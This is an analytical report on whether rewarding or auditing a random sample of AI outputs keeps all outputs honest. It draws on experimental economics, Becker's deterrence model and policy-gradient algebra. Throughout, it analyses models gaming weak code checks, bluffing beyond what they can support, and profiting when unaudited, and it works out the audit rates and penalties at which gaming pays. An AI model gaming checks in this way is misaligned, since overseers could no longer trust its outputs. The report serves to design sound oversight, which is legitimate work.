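# Does rewarding or auditing a random sample of outputs keep every output honest?

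## Background: paying for one decision in many, and grading one output in many

Sampled grading means sending a random sample of outputs to an accurate but expensive grader and rewarding those outputs based on its grades. Experimental economists have used a form of it since the 1950s, asking a volunteer to make many decisions and paying for one chosen at random. Researchers who train language models face a similar choice when a model produces thousands of answers and they can check only some of them properly. In both settings, researchers hope that the person or model will treat every output as if it counts, because any of them might. The question here is whether rewarding or auditing a random sample keeps every output honest, including the ones nobody checks.

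In this report, an output is honest if it does not claim more than the model can support, regardless of intent. A wrong answer can therefore be honest if it is expressed with appropriate doubt, but a lucky guess presented as an established result is not honest. Most training experiments measure whether an output that passed a check was correct, which is easier to measure than honesty. Their results bear on honesty only where the model also presented its wrong answer as right.

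### Why only some outputs get the accurate grader

The accurate grader is often a person, and people grade slowly. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that OpenAI built from real work tasks in 44 occupations. Experts ranked finished pieces of work without being told who or what had made each one, and a single comparison took over an hour on average. A small training run might use 256 outputs per step for 40 steps, so grading every output at an hour each would take more than 10,000 hours of expert time.

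The usual remedy is a cheaper grader. Patwardhan and colleagues trained one for their benchmark, and it agreed with the human experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% agreement between one expert and another. But agreement on a fixed set of outputs is weak evidence about a grader that a model trains against, because the outputs change as the model learns. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on errors in automatic checks, describes a verifier (an automatic grader that accepts or rejects answers) that had no reference answer to compare against. It rejected 68% of the wrong answers at first, but only 17% once the model producing the answers was stronger. Other cheap graders miss certain errors from the start. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a verifier that checked only a model's final decision could not separate faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, since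 both contained the right decision word.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda for the field, describes an office-cleaning robot whose owner would like to reward it according to how happy a user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Such long inspections are impractical, so the owner rewards the robot for a lack of visible dirt, and the robot can earn that reward by sweeping the mess under the rug. The paper proposes showing a learning system its true reward on only a random subset of episodes. It left open whether a system that saw the true reward on 10% of episodes could learn nearly as quickly as one that saw it every time.

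The question of honesty has had less attention than the question of speed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output, and no documented case of a leading AI lab using the protocols researchers have proposed for stretching limited oversight. The evidence therefore has to come from smaller training runs and from much older experiments with people.

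### Where random payment came from

Economists started paying volunteers for one randomly chosen decision because paying for every decision changes what volunteers decide. They weren't trying to reduce checking, since checking a volunteer's decision takes them no effort.

Healy's *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture slides on the theory of experiments, traces the idea to a 1954 example from the statistician Leonard Savage. A hot man likes a swim best, then a shower, then a glass of beer. If he can choose one of the three, he takes the swim. Offering him the other two afterwards wouldn't show whether he prefers the shower to the beer, because he would then be choosing between a swim with a shower and a swim with a beer. Savage credited the solution to his mentor W. Allen Wallis. The man ranks all three, two are drawn at random, and he gets whichever of the two he ranked higher. A false ranking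 can only hurt him. If he ranks the beer above the shower and that pair is drawn, he gets the beer, which he wanted less. Savage later added that he had seen the French economist Maurice Allais use the same device, and Healy lists Allais's 1953 work as an early use.

A version for prices is named after Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, who described it in *Measuring utility by a single-response sequential method* (1964). A person states how much an item is worth to them, and the experimenter draws a random amount of money. If the draw is below the stated value, the person gets the item. Otherwise they get the money. Each possible draw is in effect a separate choice between the item and that amount of money. By stating a value, the person makes all these choices at once, and the draw determines which one counts. Suppose someone claims an item is worth $8 to them when it is really worth $5. If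 the draw is $6, they get the item instead of the $6 they would have received by stating its true value.

Later experimenters had further reasons for not paying for everything. Healy gives the case of a volunteer who plays a simple matching game, in which both players earn $1 if their moves match, and who also earns $1 for correctly guessing the other player's move. A volunteer paid for both can make one move and guess that the other player will make the opposite one, which guarantees exactly $1. The guess then no longer shows what the volunteer believes. Earnings from one task can also affect choices in the next, so someone who has just kept $90 may take more risks.

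Random payment spread but never became standard practice. Healy's tally for 2011 covers 59 experiments in leading economics journals and the specialist journal *Experimental Economics*. Of these, 27 had a single task, so the problem didn't arise. Of the other 32, 18 paid for every task, eight paid for one at random, four paid for several at random, and two did something else. The method is called the random lottery incentive here, but its other names include "random problem selection" and "pay one randomly".

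### Terms from the theory of choice

Experimenters who use the random lottery incentive want isolation, which means that the volunteer makes each decision as if it were the only one. But a volunteer who makes six decisions and then rolls a die to see which one pays has chosen all six possible prizes of a single gamble. Whether it is sensible to treat each decision separately depends on how that volunteer values gambles.

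The standard theory, expected utility, values a gamble by averaging the utilities of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability. An outcome's utility is a number for how much the person likes it. Under independence, a central axiom of the theory, mixing two gambles with the same third gamble does not change which of the two a person prefers. For example, someone who prefers a holiday to a bicycle also prefers a coin flip between the holiday and a book to a coin flip between the bicycle and the same book. Reduction is a separate assumption about gambles whose prizes are themselves gambles. A person who reduces treats a half chance of a ticket that wins half the time as a plain one-in-four chance of winning.

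The last of these ideas, statewise monotonicity, requires no averaging. Healy illustrates it with a six-sided die and two bundles of prizes. The bundles match on four faces. On another face, the first bundle pays $25 and the second pays $24. On the last face, the first gives a Twix and the second gives a Mars bar. Anyone who likes money and prefers Twix to Mars bars should take the first bundle, because it is at least as good on every face and better on two.

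Statewise monotonicity seems much easier to accept than expected utility, and Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2019), in *Incentives in experiments with objective lotteries*, base the theoretical case for paying one decision at random on it. They also note that anyone who satisfies both statewise monotonicity and reduction must satisfy expected utility. A person who violates expected utility, as many people do in experiments, must therefore give up one of these conditions, and paying one decision at random is safe only if they give up reduction and keep statewise monotonicity.

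### Random payment and random audit

Under full grading, the accurate grader checks every output, and its verdict determines the reward. Under sampled grading, it checks each output with probability *p*, the grading rate. This definition doesn't specify what happens to the outputs outside the sample, and that choice matters a great deal.

In random payment, outputs outside the sample earn nothing. The economist's lottery works this way, and so does the simplest scheme in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, where the learning system ignores any episode without a reward. In random audit, outputs outside the sample keep the proxy reward, which is the reward given by a fallible grader that takes fewer resources to run. A developer who already has such a grader will be reluctant to discard its scores, so random audit is the natural choice in training. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues,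 2026) studies a setting in which a model writes code, a weak check runs some tests that the model can learn to game, and a stronger check takes too many resources to run on every answer. An answer that games the tests and does not get the strong check keeps its full reward.

It is hard to do entirely without the accurate grader. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that you cannot tell whether any accepted answers are wrong from the complete record of a training run, with every prompt, answer and verdict of the cheap verifier, because the record would look the same either way. Finding out requires information from outside the record. They call this an audit, and it shows whether an accepted answer was really correct.

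A little algebra shows how much the two schemes differ. An output is a bluff if it claims more than the model can support and the proxy rewards it for doing so. Suppose the accurate grader gives an honest output *d* more reward than a bluff, while the proxy gives the bluff *g* more. Assume for now that honesty takes no extra effort.

Under random payment, only the accurate grader ever pays, so honesty comes out ahead on average by *p* × *d*. That is positive at any grading rate above zero. Checking one output in a thousand still leaves honesty the better policy, if only by a sliver. (If honesty does take effort, worth *c*, then *p* × *d* has to exceed *c*, and a sliver may not be enough.)

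Under random audit, the bluff collects its advantage whenever the accurate grader is not looking. Honesty wins only if

*p* × *d* > (1 − *p*) × *g*

The left side is the expected penalty for bluffing, which is the probability of being caught times the size of the penalty. The right side is the expected gain from bluffing without being caught. If *g* is 1, the penalty *d* must exceed 1 at a grading rate of one half, 9 at one in ten, and 99 at one in a hundred. Random payment has no such threshold, so evidence that it works does not automatically apply to random audit.

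The rewards in one experiment by Li and colleagues illustrate the rule. Their model solved programming problems from LeetCode. An answer that passed the weak check earned 3.5, a well-formed answer that failed it earned 0.5, and an answer that was caught gaming it earned −2.5. When the model cannot solve a problem, the honest alternative is to fail and earn 0.5. Gaming the check then gains 3 if the answer isn't audited and loses 3 if it is, so honesty earns more on average only when the audit rate is above one half. The budget allowed for checking about a third of the answers that passed. The incentive to game the check is concentrated on problems the model cannot solve, because on the others a correct answer also earns 3.5 from the weak check, so *g* is zero and any auditing at all makes honesty the better choice.

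### Two senses of "incentive"

A person and a model differ in ways the algebra so far leaves out. A volunteer in an economics laboratory reads the rules, may or may not think about the draw, and then decides. The volunteer weighs the incentive when deciding, so attitudes to risk matter, as does whether the volunteer reduces compound gambles.

For each prompt, a language model has some probability of producing each possible answer. Training shifts those probabilities, whether or not the model weighs its options. In a policy gradient method (the "policy" is the model's rule for producing outputs), the trainer samples some outputs, scores them, and adjusts the model so that an output becomes more likely in proportion to how far its reward exceeds a baseline. Outputs that score below the baseline become less likely.

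GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, is a policy gradient method that takes its baseline from a group of answers to the same prompt. In its simplest form the update is

update = Σ *A*ᵢ ∇ log π(*y*ᵢ | *x*), with *A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − *r̄*

Here π(*y*ᵢ | *x*) is the model's probability of giving answer *y*ᵢ to prompt *x*, and ∇ log π(*y*ᵢ | *x*) is the direction to move the model's parameters to make that answer more likely. The advantage *A*ᵢ sets how far to move the parameters and whether to make the answer more or less likely. It is the answer's reward *r*ᵢ minus the group's average *r̄*. Many versions also divide this difference by the spread of rewards in the group.

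For example, if four of sixteen answers to one LeetCode problem game the weak check and the other twelve fail honestly, the rewards above give 3.5 to each of the four and 0.5 to each of the twelve. The average is 1.25, so each of the four has an advantage of +2.25 and each honest failure has −0.75, and the update makes gaming the check more likely. If the strong check catches all four, they get −2.5 each and the average drops to −0.25. The advantages keep their sizes but switch signs, to −2.25 for each of the four and +0.75 for each honest failure, so the update makes gaming the check less likely.

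An incentive in this second sense is whatever a training update makes more likely. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the model knows that audits exist or on its attitude to risk. The inequality for random audit still applies, but it now describes the average direction of many small updates rather than a comparison the volunteer made before choosing. Both senses can also apply to the same model. If a model has learned from its prompt or its training that someone audits one answer in ten, it might take those odds into account when it answers, and the economists' questions about choice under a random draw would then apply to it too.

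## The case that one randomly paid decision keeps every decision truthful

The economists' case begins with a short calculation. A volunteer makes *n* decisions and the experimenter pays for one of them, each having the same chance, 1/*n*, of being the one that counts. Write *x*ᵢ for the volunteer's answer to decision *i*, and *u*(*x*ᵢ) for the utility of what that answer pays. A volunteer who follows expected utility values the whole session at

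(1/*n*) *u*(*x*₁) + (1/*n*) *u*(*x*₂) + … + (1/*n*) *u*(*x*ₙ)

Each answer appears in exactly one term. Changing the answer to decision 3 changes only *u*(*x*₃), so the best answer to decision 3 is the one that would be best if there were no other decisions. The same is true of every other decision, and this property is called isolation. The decisions don't need equal chances of counting. If decision *i* counts with probability *p*ᵢ, its term becomes *p*ᵢ *u*(*x*ᵢ), and the best answer stays the same as long as *p*ᵢ is above zero. The argument also holds if the volunteer dislikes risk, since *u* can have any shape.

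The calculation applies the independence axiom. For decision 3, the answers to all the other decisions amount to a third gamble that stays the same whichever way the volunteer answers, so they can't reverse the volunteer's preference.

Savage thought that his device with the hot man and his beer needed only two things. The man must believe that any pair might come up, and his preference between two options must not depend on whether the third is also available. Later economists thought the device also needed expected utility, which many volunteers violate. Healy traces that belief to a 1987 theorem by Karni and Safra about experiments that ask people to state prices. But Karni and Safra had also assumed reduction without stating it, and so do the counterexamples based on rank-dependent utility (a theory in which people distort probabilities according to how good the outcome is). For years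 nobody had worked out whether the device failed because of the violations of expected utility or because of reduction.

### Truth on every face of the die

Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2018), in *Incentives in Experiments*, separated the two. Their simple model of an experiment has a finite set of objects, which can be anything, such as snacks, sums of money, lottery tickets or moves in a game. The volunteer has a ranking of these objects. The experimenter presents a list of decision problems, each a set of two or more objects, and the volunteer chooses one object from each. A payment rule then determines the payment from all the volunteer's answers.

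The difficulty is that the volunteer's ranking covers single objects, while the payment is usually not a single object. Under random payment, it is a bundle with a prize for each face of the die. If the experimenter pays for every decision, it is a pile of all the objects the volunteer named. The volunteer therefore needs a second ranking, over payments, which the first doesn't fully determine. The two rankings must agree on payments that give the same object on every face. Beyond that, a volunteer could prefer one bundle to another for any reason, including that its prizes match.

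Azrieli and colleagues call an experiment incentive compatible if, for every ranking of objects and every ranking of payments they allow, the truthful list of answers earns a payment at least as good as any other list earns, and strictly better than any untruthful list earns. The payment must be strictly better because an experimenter wants the answers themselves, and a volunteer who loses nothing by lying might lie. An auction designer, by contrast, often doesn't mind if bidders are indifferent between lying and telling the truth, as long as the right person gets the item.

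If the experimenter allows every possible ranking of payments, only an experiment with a single decision passes this test. With more decisions, some assumption has to rule out the odder rankings, and Azrieli and colleagues proved that statewise monotonicity is enough. To follow the proof, suppose a volunteer prefers tea to coffee, an apple to a banana, and $5 to a mug. The volunteer makes three decisions, one for each pair, and a die roll picks which one pays.

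| Answers | Decision 1 pays | Decision 2 pays | Decision 3 pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| All truthful | tea | apple | $5 |
| One false | tea | banana | $5 |
| Two false | coffee | banana | $5 |

Each column's prize depends on only one answer, so a false answer changes only the prize in its own column, where the volunteer gets something they like less. The truthful row is therefore at least as good as any other row in every column, and better in at least one. Statewise monotonicity is the assumption that people prefer such a row, so the volunteer prefers to answer every question truthfully. This proof works for any number of decisions and any objects.

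The volunteer only has to think that each decision could be the one that pays. The argument doesn't use averages or probabilities, so it still works if the volunteer thinks the die is loaded or has no opinion about its odds.

### What reduction puts back

Statewise monotonicity, though it looks mild, can conflict with what people do when the objects are themselves gambles and the volunteer reduces compound gambles to their overall probabilities. Suppose a volunteer prefers gamble A to gamble B, and let C be any third gamble. The experimenter offers two bundles that depend on a coin toss. The first gives A on heads and C on tails, and the second gives B on heads and C on tails. By monotonicity the volunteer prefers the first, since it is better on heads and the same on tails.

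A volunteer who reduces sees the first bundle as a single gamble, half A and half C, and the second as another, half B and half C. They must therefore prefer the A mixture to the B mixture. The same reasoning works for a coin with any bias and for any C, so this requirement is again the independence axiom. So random payment can fail only with people who reduce but violate independence.

Several theories of choice describe people who violate expected utility theory but would still answer truthfully. Healy lists regret theory and the original version of prospect theory, in which people first simplify a problem by setting aside whatever the alternatives have in common. He also lists a family of theories in which people replace each gamble the die could select with the sure amount they would accept in its place. They then treat the die roll as a simple gamble over those amounts. A preferred gamble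 has a higher sure amount, so the truthful answer gives them the higher amount if the die picks that decision.

Experimenters worry about people who reduce but violate the standard theory, and such people were rare in a 2007 experiment by Yoram Halevy that Healy draws on. Halevy asked volunteers to value a $2 bet on the color of a marble from each of four urns. One urn had five red and five black marbles, and another had ten marbles in an unknown mix. For the last two, a random draw with stated odds set the mix, so a person who reduces should value them exactly like the first. Of the volunteers, 77% failed to reduce and valued the unknown urn differently from the known one, 16% reduced and valued the two alike, and 6% valued them alike without reducing. Only 1% reduced and still valued the unknown urn differently.

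That is encouraging, but less decisive than the 1% suggests. People can depart from the standard theory in ways other than treating unknown odds differently from known ones, so the 16% could still violate independence when all the odds are known. Halevy also paid for all four valuations, which has its own problems.

### Why nothing else works as well

Azrieli and colleagues also found that hardly any other payment rules keep every answer truthful when monotonicity is the only assumption. On each face of the die, the rule must pay the volunteer's favorite from a set of objects, and the answers must always reveal that favorite. The sets offered in the decisions qualify, and a few others can too. For example, a volunteer who has chosen between *x* and *y*, *y* and *z*, and *x* and *z* has shown which of the three they like best, so the experimenter could safely pay that one, although the volunteer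 never faced all three together.

In most experiments the decisions don't overlap like this, and the only additions left are fixed payments. For example, the experimenter could add a seventh outcome to a six-way draw and pay $10 if it comes up. The volunteer's answers can't change that payment, so it gives them no reason to lie.

The theorem applies to grading AI outputs when a random sample is paid, because outputs outside the sample get a fixed payment of zero. It does not apply when a random sample is audited, because unaudited outputs get a proxy reward that depends on the output. A bluff then does better than an honest output whenever the accurate grader doesn't check it, so honesty is no longer a dominant strategy.

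The 2018 result lets volunteers hold any beliefs about the die. Real dice have known odds, and a volunteer who accepts those odds may care only about how likely each prize is, not which face delivers it. In *Incentives in experiments with objective lotteries*, the same three economists adapted monotonicity to this case. It now means preferring one lottery to another whenever, for every prize, it gives at least as high a chance of getting that prize or something at least as good, and for at least one prize a higher chance. Random payment still keeps every decision truthful under this condition, because any lie moves probability from a more liked object to a less liked one.

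Some new rules also keep volunteers truthful. With the same three choices among *x*, *y* and *z*, paying one at random gives the favorite two times in three and the second choice one time in three. Healy shows that the experimenter could instead give the favorite with probability 0.6 and the second choice with probability 0.4. Volunteers still do best by telling the truth, although no draw among their actual choices could produce those odds for every possible ranking. Giving the favorite with probability 0.4 and the second choice with probability 0.6 would fail, because a volunteer would gain by pretending to like the second choice best. Rules like these need overlapping decisions, which few experiments have. The three economists concluded that paying for one random decision is still the only rule that works for general use. They proved this for volunteers who are never indifferent between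 two objects. Allowing indifference may rule out some workable rules but cannot add any, and paying for one random decision still works.

### What goes wrong when every decision pays

In theory, paying for every decision can distort answers that paying for one random decision would keep truthful. Paying for everything keeps answers truthful only if a person's favorites from each choice, taken together, are better than any other combination they could have chosen, and this can fail for ordinary reasons. For example, someone offered an apple or a left shoe, and then a banana or a right shoe, may prefer the fruit each time but still take both shoes, because a pair of shoes is worth more to them than two pieces of fruit. If a coin flip decides which choice pays, they can get at most one shoe, so they choose the fruit both times.

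The value of one cash payment can depend on another, as with a pair of shoes. In the matching game from the previous section, the volunteer earns $1 for a matching move and $1 for a correct guess. Suppose the volunteer is risk-averse, with a utility equal to the square root of the dollars earned, and thinks there is a 60% chance that the other player will go left. The volunteer can answer truthfully by playing left and guessing left, or hedge by playing left and guessing right.

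| | Both tasks pay | A coin picks one task to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Play left, guess left | $2 with probability 0.6, utility 0.85 | $1 with probability 0.6, utility 0.60 |
| Play left, guess right | $1 for certain, utility 1.00 | $1 with probability 0.5, utility 0.50 |

When both tasks pay, the volunteer hedges against a failed match by reporting a guess they don't believe. The truthful guess is worth the risk only if they are at least about 71% sure of the other player's move. When a coin toss decides which task pays, the hedge doesn't work, because only one task ever pays and so the guess can't make up for a failed match. Anyone more than 50% sure of the other player's move then guesses truthfully.

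Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues found in *Belief elicitation in experiments* that many volunteers hedge when the chance to do so is easy to see and the incentive is strong. Hedging can also distort the choices of players who don't hedge, since some expect others to do it and change their own moves in response.

Hedging works because the volunteer's two payments move in opposite directions, but a portfolio effect requires only that they don't move together. An economics newsletter from Ohio State University gives the example of someone who hates risk and must choose several times between a safe treasury bill and a risky stock. They might pick the stock every time, because a collection of stocks can be fairly safe even when each one is risky.

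In Healy's example, a volunteer faces five choices between a safe lottery that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a risky one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize is the same for both lotteries and rises from 10% in the first choice to 90% in the last. In the middle choice, where it is 50%, the risky lottery pays $1.98 on average with a standard deviation of $1.88, or 95% of the average. All five risky lotteries together pay $9.88 on average. If their draws are independent, the standard deviation of the total is $3.46, or 35% of the average. So someone who would refuse the middle risky lottery by itself could reasonably accept it if all five choices were paid.

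Healy puts another decision before these five, in which the volunteer divides $100 with a stranger. Suppose the volunteer keeps $90 and again has square-root utility. With no earlier winnings, the safe lottery in the middle choice is worth the same to them as $1.79 for certain and the risky one as $1.30, so they play safe. With $90 already in hand, the safe lottery is worth $1.80 and the risky one $1.97, so they switch. Economists call this a wealth effect. The calculation assumes that the volunteer thinks about the session's earnings separately from their savings, since $90 would change little next to a large bank balance. The effect would make it hard for an experimenter to tell whether generous people are also cautious, because keeping more money can itself make a volunteer take more risk. Random payment removes the wealth effect because the volunteer gets either the $90 or the prize from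 one lottery, never both.

If people choose differently when every decision pays than when one randomly selected decision pays, that doesn't show that random payment distorts their choices. The right comparison is between random payment and a single decision that is certain to pay.

In 2011, experimenters had not settled on one way to pay volunteers. In Healy's tally, paying for every task was the most common method, especially in games. Of the 22 game experiments with more than one task, 13 paid for every task and four paid for one at random. Of the ten individual-choice experiments with more than one task, five paid for every task and four paid for one at random. Games are also where volunteers can use a second task, such as a guess about the other player, to hedge.

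### Conditions the decisions have to meet

The proof requires the experimenter to fix the list of decisions in advance. It can fail if an early answer changes a later decision. Healy gives the example of a volunteer who picks a favorite from *a*, *b* and *c*, then picks again from the remaining two. Suppose the volunteer ranks them in that order and each decision is equally likely to be paid. Answering truthfully gives an equal chance of getting *a* or *b*. Naming *b* first and *a* second gives the same chances, so the volunteer loses nothing by lying. If the second decision instead has a 60% chance of being paid, lying is better because it raises the chance of getting *a* from 40% to 60%.

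People may also choose an option they don't prefer in order to learn something from it. A volunteer who proposes how to split $10 may prefer the safe 5–5 split but try 9–1 in the first round to learn whether the other player rejects it. Healy's remedy is to ask the other player beforehand whether they would accept 9–1, and to tell the proposer the answer whichever split the proposer chooses.

Researchers still rely on the theorem in experiments that don't quite meet this condition. *I Choose For You* (Agranov, Echenique and Saito, 2026) compared the risks people take for themselves with those they take for others. Each of 300 participants filled in 20 lists of choices, and some of the answers set the amounts in later lists. The experimenters argued that participants were very unlikely to spot the connection, because the amounts were first adjusted by several constants. They cited the 2018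 result for the payment rule. They selected 20% of the participants for a bonus and paid each of those for one randomly drawn row of one list.

If every list was equally likely to come up, each had a one-in-a-hundred chance of paying. An answer that would lose someone $1 if its list came up therefore cost them a penny on average. The theorem holds however small the loss, since it concerns only which answer is better. But careful thought takes effort, and the theorem doesn't establish that people will make that effort over a penny.

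The theorem also covers choices from sets, and this leaves out some questions an experimenter might want to ask. *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments* (Kumar, 2026) considers surveys that ask which products a person would accept. If the truthful answer must be the person's best choice on every face of the die, an experimenter can ask for their favorite acceptable product or for all the acceptable ones. But if there are three products, no such payment rule can get people to truthfully name their top two without ranking them. Suppose someone likes tea best, then coffee, then cocoa. If they truthfully list tea and coffee, some face of the die may give them coffee when listing tea and cocoa would have given them tea.

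The last condition is that the volunteer has one fixed ranking and never makes a mistake. Azrieli and colleagues assume this, and they note in *Incentives in experiments with objective lotteries* that once behavior can be random, even the definition of incentive compatibility becomes unclear. The assumption is roughly true of a volunteer choosing between tea and coffee. But a language model in training gives different answers to the same prompt by design, so the case for grading a sample of its outputs needs a different argument.

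## The case that grading a sample trains a model as full grading would

There are two arguments that grading a sample should train a model to behave as full grading would. The older one comes from the economics of crime and assumes an agent who weighs the size of a penalty against the chance of receiving it. The other comes from statistics and concerns only the average training update, so it doesn't require that assumption.

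### Rarer checks, larger penalties

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offense when they expect more utility from it than from using their time and money in other ways. If the offense brings in *Y*, and conviction has probability *p* and costs the offender *f*, the expected utility of the offense is

*p* U(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) U(*Y*)

For someone indifferent to risk, this simplifies to *Y* − *pf*. Only the expected penalty *pf* matters, so a $50 fine that every offender pays deters as much as a $5,000 fine that one in a hundred pays. Catching people takes police and courts, while raising a fine costs very little. Becker concluded that if offenders are indifferent to risk, society loses least when *p* is close to zero and *f* is high enough to make up for it. If offenders dislike risk, the case is stronger, because a rare large penalty then deters more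 than a frequent small one with the same average.

Becker's rule is the same as the condition for random audit, *p* × *d* > (1 − *p*) × *g*, but it counts the penalty differently. Becker assumes that an offender who is caught keeps the gain and pays a fine. A model caught bluffing loses the proxy's extra reward *g* and ends up *d* below an honest output, so its fine in Becker's sense is *d* + *g*, and the condition becomes *p* × (*d* + *g*) > *g*. In the LeetCode experiment by Li and colleagues, gaming the weak check gained 3 compared with an honest answer if nobody audited it and lost 3 if somebody did, so the fine was 6. At an audit rate of one third, the expected penalty is 2, which is less than the gain of 3. Lowering the reward for a caught answer from −2.5 to anything below −5.5 would raise the fine above 9 and make honesty the better choice without more audits.

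Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied Becker's rule to language models in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*. In their model, a persuasive wrong answer brings some extra gain, and honesty is the better strategy if the audit probability times the gap between the good and bad rewards exceeds that gain. They define an incentive as whatever the training signal makes more likely.

Long before Becker, Jeremy Bentham advised making a punishment more severe the less certain it is. Becker pointed out that this is right when authorities can't choose the probability of punishment, but that those who can choose both probability and severity will often want to raise both for worse offenses. A developer with a fixed grading budget can't choose the probability, so Bentham's advice applies.

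Becker also saw limits to the rule. Judges and juries may refuse to convict if the punishment is very harsh. Rare penalties also treat equally guilty people very unequally. The variance of the penalty is *p*(1 − *p*)*f*², so if the expected penalty is held at 1, the variance is 1 when half of offenders pay, 9 when one in ten pays, and 99 when one in a hundred pays. The rule also depends on offenders' attitudes to risk. Studies of seven felonies had found that offenders usually responded more to the probability of conviction than to the size of the punishment. In Becker's theory, that means they liked risk, so rare large penalties would deter them less than frequent small ones.

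### The average update

A policy gradient update has no attitude to risk. Write *R*(*y*) for the reward the accurate grader would give output *y*, and ∇ log π(*y* | *x*) for the direction that makes *y* more likely. Under full grading the average update is

E[*R*(*y*) ∇ log π(*y* | *x*)]

Now let *Z* be 1 if the output goes to the accurate grader and 0 if it doesn't, with probability *p* of being 1 whatever the output contains. The trainer divides each observed reward by *p* and counts the rest as zero. The average update is then

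E[(*Z*/*p*) *R*(*y*) ∇ log π(*y* | *x*)]

= E[(E[*Z* | *y*]/*p*) *R*(*y*) ∇ log π(*y* | *x*)]

= E[*R*(*y*) ∇ log π(*y* | *x*)]

The last step holds because E[*Z* | *y*] equals *p* for every output. If one output in ten is graded, each graded output represents ten, so its reward is multiplied by ten. Survey statisticians have long used the same correction, called Horvitz–Thompson weighting, to estimate totals from samples.

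Becker's formula puts the penalty inside a utility function U, whose curvature determines how the offender feels about risk. The training update is instead proportional to the reward, so a reward of 10 that arrives one time in ten moves the model as far on average as a reward of 1 that arrives every time.

This holds for one update from a given starting point. Over a whole run, very large steps can produce something that looks like risk aversion. Suppose a model is equally likely to be honest or to bluff, and full grading would add 1 to the log-odds of honesty in a single step, raising honesty from 50% to 73%. A one-in-ten chance of adding 10 has the same average effect on the log-odds, but it raises honesty to nearly 100% one time in ten and leaves it at 50% the other nine times, for an average of 55%. If the steps are a hundred times smaller, both schemes give about 50.25%.

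Dividing by *p* is sometimes unnecessary. In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) studied a simplified language model that receives a reward of 1 for the single correct response to a prompt and 0 for any other. In their basic update, a reward of zero leaves the model unchanged. If a trainer skipped the ungraded outputs, each training step would be the same as in a fully graded run on only the sampled outputs, though the trainer would need to generate more outputs to make the same progress. Their bounds on training time count reward queries, and sampling doesn't reduce the number needed.

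### The price in noise

The sampled update is right on average but noisier. If an output is equally likely to earn 0 or 1, its score has a variance of 0.25 under full grading. At *p* = 0.1, with graded scores divided by *p* and ungraded outputs counted as zero, the score is 10 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0. The average is still 0.5, but the average square is 5, so the variance is 5 − 0.25 = 4.75.

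Half of the excess variance over full grading comes from treating ungraded outputs as if they were wrong. The trainer can avoid this by subtracting a baseline of 0.5 before dividing by *p*, so that an ungraded output counts as average. The score is then +5 or −5 for graded outputs and 0 for the rest, with a variance of 2.5. The baseline doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities of all outputs sum to one and the average update from a constant reward is therefore zero.

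A better guess than a constant reduces the noise further. If the trainer uses a guess *b* for every output and corrects it whenever the accurate grader checks, the variance is

Var(*R*) + ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × E[(*R* − *b*)²]

| Grading | Guess for each output | Variance of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Every output | none needed | 0.25 |
| One in ten | 0 | 4.75 |
| One in ten | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| One in ten | a cheap grader's verdict, right nine times in ten | 1.15 |

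With a baseline of 0.5, grading one output in ten gives ten times the variance of full grading. Averaging the noise down to the same level therefore takes ten times as many outputs but the same number of grades. A batch of 2,560 outputs with 256 graded is about as informative as a fully graded batch of 256. Sampling lets a developer cover more outputs with the same number of grades, but without a good cheap grader it doesn't make each grade more informative.

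In *A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward*, Takehi, Asami and colleagues (2025) developed the version with a better guess, for use in systems such as recommendation services, where few users leave a rating but many click. Training on clicks alone would teach the system to get clicks. Their method predicts each rating from the clicks and, where a rating exists, adds the prediction error divided by the chance of seeing a rating. They proved that the average update equals the one complete ratings would give, and that the noise falls if the clicks help predict the ratings.

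The same correction makes random auditing equivalent to full grading on average. Every output gets its proxy reward, and an audited output also gets the difference between its true and proxy rewards, divided by *p*. With the LeetCode rewards and an audit rate of one third, an answer caught gaming would have to receive 3.5 + 3 × (−2.5 − 3.5) = −14.5. This is Becker's larger penalty again, but harsher than the −5.5 at which gaming stops being advantageous, because it has to reproduce the whole effect of full grading.

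Researchers who wanted to save computation have found evidence that this kind of weighting works in practice. Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Are Needed*, graded every answer but computed updates from a random subset of its tokens, the word pieces a model writes, each weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection. Models trained on half the tokens did as well on mathematics problems as models trained on all the tokens. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Group-Based Policy Optimization*, randomly dropped some prompts and some of the less informative answers and reweighted the rest. Compared with ordinary GRPO, one model trained 2.37 times as fast and scored 3.36% higher on average.

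Both results come from much higher sampling rates than a developer short of expert graders could use. The factor (1 − *p*)/*p* in the variance formula is 1 at a sampling rate of one half, 9 at one in ten, and 99 at one in a hundred. Sang and colleagues found that training became unstable when they lowered the rate past the point where gradient clipping, a cap on the size of each update, began to dominate.

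### Why GRPO needs whole groups

Because GRPO computes its baseline from the grades within a group, a single graded answer is of little use by itself. With groups of eight and a one-in-ten chance of grading each answer, 43% of groups have no graded answer, 38% have exactly one, and about 19% have two or more to compare. Nearly half of all grades go to answers that are the only graded ones in their group.

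Nomand, Voss and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, wrote the update in a form that makes the problem plain. If each answer's baseline is the average reward of the others in its group, the update is the average over all pairs of

½ (*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ)(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)

where *r* is an answer's reward and *s* is the direction that makes it more likely. A pair contributes only if both rewards are known. Sampling answers independently at one in ten reveals one pair in a hundred, and each of those pairs has to count a hundred times to keep the average right. If the trainer draws one prompt in ten and grades all eight answers to it, the expected number of grades is the same, but one pair in ten is complete and needs a weight of only ten.

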